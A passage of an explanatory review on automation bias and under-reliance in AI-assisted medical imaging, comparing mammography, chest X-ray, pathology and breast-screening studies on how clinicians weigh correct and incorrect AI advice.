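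That figure understates the risk, because wrong advice can only overturn an answer that would have been correct without AI. The pathologists did not follow the AI in the other 27 of the 120 readings. Even if they would have been right without AI in all 27, at most 39 correct answers were at risk, and the AI's errors overturned at least 31% of them. AI assistance still did far more good than harm in the trial, since 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right and only 32 got worse for any reason.

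Researchers must also decide when to collect the unaided answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) uses data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. This sequence shows directly who changed their mind. But people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it, and radiologists don't usually write down a diagnosis before they look at an alert.

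The alternative is to hold the two readings weeks apart, but people are inconsistent even without new advice. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) re-analysed a British trial of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Fifty readers had judged each case once with the marks and once without. The marks had no significant effect on average accuracy, yet about 28% of decisions about whether to recall a woman for more tests differed between the two readings. Some of those changes would have happened even if readers had seen no marks either time. To separate the effect of advice from ordinary inconsistency, an experiment needs some scans that people read twice without AI.

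### When the AI marks nothing

The British trial contained too few cancers that the software had missed, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a harder set. It had 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and the software had failed to mark 20 of the 30 correctly. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's output. They found so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without that output.

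| | Recalled with software | Recalled without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |

The biggest gap was on cancers with no marks at all, which most closely match the scans a triage tool leaves unflagged. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

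The two groups were not randomised, however. Twelve of the 20 readers with software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The group with software also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, so its members may have been less inclined to recall anyone. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the groups' recall rates differed by 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. But a general reluctance to recall would matter most on borderline cases, so the difference between those two gaps can't be attributed to automation bias alone.

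The readers had learned during the trial that the software caught most cancers, and many did not notice that it had become much worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues propose two ways missing marks could mislead a reader. The reader might search less carefully and never see the cancer, or might see something suspicious and decide it was harmless because the software had not marked it. The report would be the same in both cases, but eye tracking may be able to distinguish them. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, found that showing the software's output changed how long radiologists looked at a lesion, how soon they first looked at it and how much of the lungs they covered.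 A radiologist who covers less of an unflagged scan is probably searching less, while one who looks at a lesion for several seconds and then reports nothing has probably seen and dismissed it.

A more recent breast-screening experiment supports the result on missed cancers. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), ten readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without AI while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The same people read the cases both times, so differences between groups can't explain the drop. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

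### When the AI suggests the wrong answer

The best-known experiment on wrong suggestions also used mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps determine the patient's next steps. The radiologists believed an AI had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

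| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that were too high on the scale. Their average bias score on those cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

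Disagreement from inexperienced radiologists was a poor sign that the AI had erred. They departed from about 20% of the right suggestions and correctly overruled about 20% of the wrong ones, though they may have replaced some other wrong suggestions with a different wrong rating. Disagreement from very experienced radiologists was more informative, because they departed from 18% of the right suggestions and at least 46% of the wrong ones.

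The experiment had no readings without AI, so it "can't show causation", according to Grayson Baird, who worked on a similar study at Brown University and was quoted in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance*. His criticism is fair when applied to the size of the effect. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without AI, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 30% correctly, right suggestions raised it by about 50 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 10. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest. That probably doesn't explain the whole 60-point gap, but it may explain part of it.

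Sánchez objects that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of AI systems in clinical use, but the triage tool in the Danish emergency study was wrong on a quarter of all scans. It is also unclear whether a high error rate would make radiologists more or less likely to follow wrong advice. Radiologists who notice frequent errors may become more sceptical, in which case a more reliable tool could mislead them in a larger share of the cases it gets wrong.

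*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* included the comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI (19 of 30) and 23% with it (7 of 30). The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The numbers are small, but they make it more plausible that wrong suggestions caused much of the drop in the mammography experiment, at least among less experienced readers.

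### Chest X-rays with a sham AI

In the Brown study, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, each X-ray carried the label "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. The labels supposedly came from an AI, but a researcher had chosen them. The researcher gave 12 X-rays the wrong label, marking four cancers as normal and eight healthy patients as abnormal.

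The researchers also varied whether they told radiologists that the system would save the AI's answer. In one session they said it would not, and in two others they said the answer would stay on file. In one of those two, the display also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the label was "Abnormal". The table gives error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong labels.

| | No AI | AI result kept | AI result deleted | AI result kept, with box |
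|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled normal (4): missed | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients labelled abnormal (8): sent for CT | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI labels raised the miss rate by 18 to 30 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 29 to 35. This is direct evidence of automation bias, because the same people had read the same X-rays without AI.

The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker. The researchers dropped one radiologist who had seen through the cover story, which left five, so each miss rate rests on 20 readings and each false-alarm rate on 40. Keeping the AI's answer on file raised false alarms by 5.5 points compared with deleting it (p = 0.03), but that amounts to about two readings. The corresponding rise in missed cancers was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew boxes (p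 = 0.04), although no box appeared on the X-rays showing those cancers, because the AI had labelled them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the rest. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also have helped.

Unusually, all six radiologists also co-wrote the paper, although they did not know the experiment's purpose when they took part. They faced no legal risk from disagreeing with the AI, so a stored AI result might influence them more in a hospital, especially if they expect jurors to hold it against them. Researchers have used mock juries to test whether jurors do.

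### How much weight the AI should get

Agarwal and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that radiologists rely on AI too little. The August 2026 version of their paper describes an experiment using X-rays from 324 patients and a real algorithm that gave a probability for each disease. They planted no errors. The 227 radiologists reported their own probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists set the reference standard.

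The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When radiologists saw its predictions, their own moved about 18% closer to the algorithm's, but their average accuracy did not improve. The AI helped when it gave a disease a very low probability. It did harm when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range, or when radiologists had been confident without it that there was no disease.

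To judge whether radiologists gave the AI the right weight, the researchers compared them with an ideal Bayesian reader, one who combines the evidence as probability theory requires. The calculation uses odds, so a 20% chance of disease is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The AI's likelihood ratio is how many times more common its output is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The model is:

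log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

For the ideal reader, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as *b* greater than *d*, and automation neglect as *b* less than *d*. They used 11,420 assessments for which they had the radiologist's judgment both with and without AI. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, which is strong automation neglect.

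Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of 0.25, and the AI gives a result that is six times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the AI's evidence is entirely new, the ideal reader multiplies 0.25 by 6 to get odds of 1.5, a 60% chance. A radiologist with the estimated weights arrives at only 32%.

But the AI's evidence is rarely entirely new, because the AI and the radiologist are looking at the same X-ray. If the AI is reacting mainly to a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, its result might have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The ideal answer is then 27%, and the radiologist's 32% is too high. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. So a radiologist can give the AI too little weight in general and still move too far towards it on a particular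 scan. This second mistake explains why uncertain predictions did harm, which giving the AI too little weight could not explain alone. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while the ideal reader would have lowered them.

The estimated weights describe the average radiologist, but individuals varied, and about 48% of them did better with AI. The reference standard was the opinion of five experts rather than a confirmed diagnosis, although the main results held when the standard was constructed in several other ways.

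### Separating automation bias from anchoring

A reader's estimate of a probability or percentage can move towards the AI's without changing the reader's decision, so counting only changed decisions misses some of the AI's influence. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured shifts in estimates and changes in decisions separately. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%.

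In this study, automation bias meant a correct first answer that became wrong after wrong AI advice. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or 7%. Right advice corrected a wrong first answer 29 times, so by this count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. The two measures can differ because an estimate can improve a lot without crossing the threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones, or cross it after a small change.

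Anchoring is a shift in an expert's estimate toward the AI's, whether or not it changes the expert's decision. Suppose one expert's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, while another expert's is 10% and the AI's is 20%. If both experts move halfway to the AI's estimate, they end at 30% and 15%. The AI has raised both estimates by the same proportion, but only the first has crossed the 25% decision threshold. If the true figure is below 25%, the first expert's change is a case of automation bias.

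Rosbach and colleagues estimated the AI's influence with a regression that predicts the expert's final estimate from the expert's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's estimate (weight 0.44). Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias was equally common with and without time pressure (19 of 280 each), but the errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points instead of 19.4, so counting only changed decisions would have missed this effect.

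A weight of 0.44 may be appropriate. The paper cites research suggesting that about 0.5 is reasonable for good, independent advice, and that people usually give advice a weight of about 0.3. The AI's true influence was also probably weaker than 0.44. Even if the experts had made their second estimates without AI, those estimates would have tended to resemble the AI's, because both partly track the true percentage. A group that estimated twice without AI would show how much of the 0.44 to subtract.

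### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The studies conflict partly because they define bias differently. Bernstein and colleagues looked for extra errors when the AI's advice was wrong, but an ideal Bayesian reader would also make some of those errors. In the example above, the advice raises the ideal reader's estimate of the chance of disease from 20% to 60%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the advice has misled a reader who used it perfectly. Extra errors under wrong advice show that the AI influenced the reader, but judging whether that influence was excessive also requires knowing how often it helped.

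In the chest X-ray study, with the AI's answer on file and no box, wrong labels on 12 X-rays added about four errors per radiologist. To offset these, right labels on the other 78 would have to prevent at least that many errors, or roughly one in every 20 X-rays. Radiologists were more accurate on those 78 with the AI than without it. The overall effect in a hospital would depend on how often the tool is wrong and how many patients have the disease. Half of the patients in the experiment had cancer.

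The choice of scans also matters, because a radiologist who gives the AI little weight will still follow it when undecided. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a strongly positive AI result (a likelihood ratio of 20) would move a radiologist who was 45% sure of an abnormality to 65%, enough to change a decision made at 50%. The same result would move a radiologist who was 10% sure to only 24%. The eight healthy patients whom Bernstein and colleagues labelled abnormal fit this pattern, because radiologists had sent about half of them for a CT without any AI. The four cancers labelled normal do not, because radiologists almost never missed them without AI but missed up to a third with the wrong label. The estimated weights don't explain those misses, since a radiologist who was 90% sure of a cancer would still be 79% sure after an AI result ten times as common in healthy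 patients.

The way the advice appeared could explain some of that remaining difference. In the sham-AI study, an experimenter read "normal" or "abnormal" aloud, which is harder to ignore than a number on a screen. Triage tools also give a yes or a no. A probability shows radiologists how uncertain a prediction is, but Agarwal and colleagues found harm on uncertain predictions, so displaying uncertainty may not be enough to prevent it. Their participants had also seen 50 example cases with the AI's output and information about its accuracy, while those in the mammography experiment had seen ten suggestions, all correct. The tasks differed too. A suggestion can more easily change which exact category a radiologist chooses on a scale than whether they decide a patient needs a CT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task,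 the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

The studies also appear to conflict on experience. More experienced readers relied less on the AI in the mammography, aneurysm and pathology experiments, but Agarwal and colleagues report that experience does not reliably predict which radiologists benefit from AI. Both findings can be true if experienced readers resist correct advice as well as wrong advice, since they would then avoid some of the harm but also miss some of the benefit.

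It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. But in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more willing to overrule an AI than a person. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader than with a human (80.8% versus 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

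## Breast screening: what happens when only the AI raises a concern

The answers in those experiments did not affect any patient's care, but breast screening offers evidence from routine work. In Europe, two people usually read each mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles their disagreements. When an AI system is added as an extra reader, researchers can check how the third reader or panel handled concerns that only the AI raised, and can use later diagnoses to identify concerns that were wrongly dismissed.

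### Double reading and arbitration

In double reading, two readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, also called a consensus discussion. Of the 46 English centres in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 13 used a third reader for this and 33 used a group. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to keep the recall rate down.

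If the readers work independently, the programme can record each opinion before either reader sees the other's. A lung-scan report, by contrast, may already reflect the AI's alert.

Not all double reading is independent, though. Reporting systems in the UK let the second reader look up the first reader's opinion, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. At four of the five UK services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader was not blinded to the first. A second reader who knows that a colleague saw nothing may agree too easily, just as a radiologist may with an AI. For this reason, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues recommended blinded double reading in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021* as the best way to learn how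 individual readers perform.

### Three independent readers in Sweden

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. The 5,489 scans flagged by at least one of the three went to a consensus discussion to decide whether to recall the woman.

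| Who flagged the scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers per 100 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 9.7 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 28 |

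The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when one radiologist had flagged her scan as when only the AI had. But women recalled after an AI-only flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled after a flag from one radiologist. The difference remained for invasive cancer alone, which was found in 13% of women recalled after an AI-only flag and about 3% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

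In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers describe this pattern as "differential reliance", in which radiologists give more weight to a colleague's concern than to the AI's. Grimm's (2025) editorial, published with the study, is titled *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*.

That title overstates what the figures show. Rejecting 95% of AI-only flags is not in itself a sign of mistrust, because a perfect reader would also reject nearly all of them if only about one in a hundred flagged women had cancer. The 22% yield covers only the 86 women the panel recalled, so it would be the same however many of the 1,800 others had cancer. If none did, the panel missed no cancers, and every extra recall would have been a false alarm. If 1% did, it missed 18 cancers, almost as many as it found.

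If the panel had recalled women flagged only by the AI as often as women flagged by a single radiologist, it would have recalled 181 more women. Even if none of them had cancer, the yield for AI-only flags would have been 7%, twice the yield for a single radiologist's flags. A higher yield for the AI's flags therefore does not by itself show that the panel missed any cancers among them.

Low yields are more informative than high ones. The panel recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and 18 of them (2.9%) had cancer. These women made up nearly half of all recalls but only 8% of the cancers. If the panel recalled women with the most suspicious scans first, those with the least suspicious scans had an even lower chance of cancer than 2.9%. This suggests that the panel gave too little weight to the absence of an AI flag, although the programme might still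 think finding 18 cancers was worth 605 false alarms.

The researchers point out that the panel may have recalled fewer AI-only cases because the signs were less obvious to a radiologist, rather than because it mistrusted the AI. They planned to count the cancers diagnosed later among women who were not recalled.

For now, a German study allows a rough check on whether the Swedish panel dismissed many cancers that further tests would have revealed. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, also added an AI to two independent radiologists and let the consensus panel see its results. Subtracting their figures for double reading from those for all three readers gives 861 AI-only flags, 149 recalls and 10 cancers. The German panel recalled 17% of AI-only flags, nearly four times the Swedish share, but found about the same number of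 cancers per hundred flags (1.2 compared with 1.0). If the Swedish panel had been dismissing many cancers, the German panel should have found more, since it recalled a larger share of flags. However, the software and the women differed, and with only 10 cancers the true German rate could be anywhere from about half the Swedish one to twice as high.

### Following the overruled cases for 39 months

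*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) had the follow-up data that the Swedish analysis lacked. It used the records of 50,000 women from two London centres of the National Health Service (NHS), most of them screened in 2016. Exclusions, mainly of scans the AI could not process, left 45,602 women. The data included any cancer diagnosed in these women within 39 months, whether at the original screening, from symptoms before the next invitation (interval cancers), or at the next screening three years later.

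The researchers compared two ways of screening the same women. One used the original decisions of two human readers, and the other replaced the second reader with a Google AI. Pairs drawn from 22 accredited readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, 5,283 of them from the AI version. The arbitrators first looked at the mammograms and any earlier ones. In the AI version, they then saw the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI drew around suspicious areas, but no scores.

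The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening round. The table lists these cases alongside the AI's false recalls. The first two totals are approximate because they come from published percentages.

| What happened to the woman | AI wanted a recall | Arbitrators overruled it | Share overruled |
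|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer diagnosed later | 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer within the follow-up | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

Arbitrators upheld almost every AI recall for a cancer that the original screening had found. For cancers found only later, they overruled the AI about as often as they did for healthy women, so they did not distinguish its early detections from its false alarms.

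The AI's flags did help predict those later cancers. Excluding cancers found at the original screening, about 3.3% of the women the AI flagged for recall developed cancer within the follow-up, compared with 0.6% of the rest. But a 3.3% chance is low for a recall. After arbitration, about one in five women recalled in the AI version had cancer. To include all 93 cancers for which they overruled the AI, the arbitrators would have had to recall 2,400 women, or 26 for each cancer, and further tests might not have found the cancer so early.

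Replacing the second reader with AI did little to bring diagnoses forward. Before arbitration, at least one reader in the AI version had marked 124 of the 371 women with later cancers for recall, compared with 51 in the human version. After arbitration, 31 and 21 were still marked for recall.

In the AI version, the arbitrators kept a smaller share of both the later cancers (25% compared with 41%) and the false recalls (27% compared with 40%). The lower share of cancers looks like resistance to AI, though part of both gaps may come from the rules at one of the centres, where a recall skipped arbitration if both readers agreed on it. Two people may agree on a recall more often than a person and the AI do, especially if the second person can see the first one's opinion.

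### Whether the cancer was there to be found

A later diagnosis makes an overruled flag look like a mistake, but the cancer may have been too small to see, or may have been somewhere other than where the AI pointed. Warren and colleagues could check the location for 84 of the 93 women:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
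| One of several cancers, but not another | 4 |
| Only areas without the cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the AI flagged women who did have cancer but marked the wrong area. An arbitrator who examined the marked area and saw healthy tissue judged that area correctly, although the decision counts as a missed cancer in the study. False marks may also have made the AI less convincing. Women with cancer whose AI flag was overruled had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

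Even the 24 women with a single correct mark are not clear cases of under-reliance. For cancers diagnosed later, experts marked where the cancer would have been on the earlier mammogram, using the diagnostic images if available. An AI mark in the right place therefore doesn't prove that a person could have seen anything there.

Studies that re-read earlier mammograms suggest that often no sign of the cancer was visible. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, examined 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Radiologists found no visible sign on the earlier scan in 69% of cases and classified the other 31% as potentially missed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers classified 8 of 46 interval cancers (17%) as missed and another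 10 (22%) as showing slight but significant signs. These reviewers knew that every woman had developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to find. But interval cancers that an AI flags are probably more visible than average, so the share with visible signs may be higher among the 28 whose AI flags the London arbitrators overruled.

A fairer test of whether readers could have found a cancer is to mix such scans with those of healthy women and show them to readers who don't know the outcome. The London arbitration came close to this, and its readers did no better than chance on later cancers. They probably could not have found most of those cancers with this display, though they might have with better information about why the AI had marked an area.

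Earlier mammograms may explain some of the rejections. About 75% of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. The AI didn't use these images, while the arbitrators could see whether a suspicious area had changed since the last visit. They had reason to dismiss an area that hadn't changed, but a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the AI was unreliable for women with earlier images.

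The 13 cancers found at the original screening are the clearest errors, because people had already spotted them. But arbitrators also dismissed about 26 of the 352 such cancers when both readers were human, so they sometimes rejected correct concerns from people as well as from the AI.

### How the threshold changes the number of disagreements

Screening AI systems score each scan, and the programme sets the threshold above which a scan is flagged. A lower threshold catches more cancers but gives the panel more false flags to reject. In the London arbitration study, replacing the second reader with the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every recall. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, found no consistent effect of AI on recall rates and concluded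 that the effect appears to depend on the threshold and on how programmes arbitrate disagreements.

Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that a threshold can easily go wrong. They had set the thresholds using scans from 2016. The AI read 9,266 women's scans without influencing their care, so the human readers' decisions were independent of it.

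| | AI recalls, first threshold | First reader | AI recalls, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks, they raised the thresholds, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. Service 1 reached that target, but Service 2 stayed more than five points above it. Kelly and colleagues attribute the problem partly to newer X-ray machines and partly to human readers who had become more selective since 2016.

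If the AI had been in use, panels would have seen many more AI-only flags. They would probably also have rejected a larger share of them, even with no change in their attitude towards the AI.

### An alert after the radiologist has decided

In the German PRAIM study, AI alerts went to the individual radiologist instead of a panel. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety net" for scans that the software rates as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the scan without seeing this rating. If the radiologist calls the scan normal, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Accepting it sends the scan to a consensus conference.

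At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. The numbers fell at each step:

| Step | Number | Per 100 alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Scans rated highly suspicious | 3,959 | – |
| Alerts shown after a normal reading | 2,233 | 100 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 | 48 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 24 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 9 |

Radiologists changed their minds after nearly half of the alerts, and 38% of the resulting recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. Unlike the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, PRAIM recorded each change of mind.

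The Swedish panel recalled only 4.6% of women with AI-only flags, while German radiologists accepted a larger share of their alerts. The German safety net covered only the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, while the Swedish AI flagged 5.5%. Each German alert was about nine times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis as a Swedish AI-only flag, so German radiologists had good reason to accept more of them. The difference in acceptance therefore doesn't mean that they trusted AI more.

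Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is true only if the other radiologist had also called the scan normal, because one concerned reader was enough to trigger a consensus conference. The overall results are consistent with their claim. After adjustment for differences between the groups, AI-supported screening found one more cancer per 1,000 women than screening without AI, and 204 cancers are 0.8 per 1,000. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000, so many of the 204 could have been found anyway.

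Some may also have been cancers that would never have harmed the woman. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and doesn't always progress, made up 61 of the 204 (30%), compared with 20% of all cancers in the AI group.

The 1,156 rejected alerts are the possible cases of under-reliance, but at publication nobody knew how many of those women had cancer. If 1% did, radiologists rejected about 12 correct alerts and accepted 204, or 94% of the correct ones. If 19% did, the same rate as among accepted alerts, radiologists rejected about 219 correct alerts and accepted only 48% of the correct ones. The researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

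The acceptance rate may not apply to all radiologists or all scans, because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it for scans the software had tagged as normal and read the rest in their usual viewer, which showed no alerts. The radiologists who saw alerts may therefore have been more open to them than their colleagues.

PRAIM also recorded the opposite disagreement, in which a radiologist was concerned about a scan that the AI had tagged as normal. In the AI group, these disagreements led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers (about 1%). Cancer was also rare among such recalls in Sweden.

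### What each design can measure

None of the three designs fully shows both how many correct AI flags people rejected and what they would have decided without the AI.

| | ScreenTrustCAD | NHS arbitration study | PRAIM safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responded to the AI | Consensus panel | Pair of arbitrators | Radiologist who had just called the scan normal |
| Opinion recorded before seeing the AI's answer | From the two radiologists, not the panel | From the original first reader, not the arbitrators | From the same radiologist |
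| AI flags rejected | 95% of AI-only flags | 67% of all AI recalls | 52% of alerts shown |
| Cancers among rejected flags | Not yet counted | 93 in 2,400 | Not yet counted |
| Decisions affected patients | Yes | No | Yes |

The three rejection rates are not comparable, because they have different denominators. The NHS figure, for example, includes scans that the first reader had also wanted to recall, which arbitrators would be less likely to dismiss.

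PRAIM comes closest to measuring an individual's under-reliance. Once follow-up is complete, the rate would be the share of correct alerts radiologists saw but rejected, subject to the same doubts about which cancers were visible. The NHS study already has the follow-up, but its arbitrators made only one decision per case, after seeing the AI's marks, so it can't show whether the marks made them more or less likely to recall a woman.

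Only ScreenTrustCAD compares how panels respond to an AI's concern and to a colleague's in routine screening. But the AI and the radiologists flagged different scans, so a difference in response could be due to the images, the source of the concern, or both. To separate these effects, researchers could show panels the same scans with the same areas marked, and attribute the marks at random to an AI or a radiologist. If panels still recalled fewer women when they believed an AI had raised the concern, differences between the images could not explain the result.

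## Legal risk and stated trust as influences on disagreement

Radiologists' opinion of the software is only one possible reason for the Swedish panel's low recall rate for AI-only flags, which some commentators took as a sign of mistrust. Radiologists can also agree with a tool they don't trust, because they reached the same answer themselves or because they fear a lawsuit if they reject a flag that proves right.

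### A survey of radiologists who use a brain-bleed tool

Del Gaizo (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists from the teleradiology service in the veterans' study, where only about one AI flag in five matched the radiologist's report. The table lists the survey statements, shortened, and how many radiologists agreed with each.

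| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my reading | 33 (50.8%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |
| The AI identifies most bleeds | 21 (32.3%) |
| False alerts are rare enough to be acceptable | 12 (18.5%) |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess myself | 20 (30.8%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32.3%) |
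| I check AI-negative scans less thoroughly than usual | 4 (6.2%) |
| I would recommend that we keep using the tool | 19 (29.2%) |

About half of the radiologists did not say they trusted the AI even when it agreed with them. Their reports would still match its output on most scans, because most scans have no bleed and no flag. A high agreement rate in this service would therefore be a poor measure of trust.

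The 3.1% figure may reflect good judgement rather than stubbornness. If only one flag in five is right, a flag is much less likely to be right once a competent radiologist has read the scan and found nothing. At that rate, if a radiologist finds 95% of bleeds, correctly clears 99% of bleed-free scans, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's, only about 1% of rejected flags would be real bleeds. The statement also covers two different conflicts, a flag on a scan that seemed clear and a missing flag on a scan that seemed to show a bleed, so the answers don't correspond to either disagreement rate.

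Only a third agreed that the tool identifies most bleeds, although it had flagged about three quarters of the bleeds in the veterans' study. False alarms may have lowered their opinion of the whole system. Dixon and colleagues suspected the same effect in their students.

Only two people in the survey said they trusted the AI when they disagreed with it, so at least 19 of the 21 radiologists who felt legally vulnerable about overriding it did not say so. Legal risk gives these radiologists a reason to follow flags they don't believe, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

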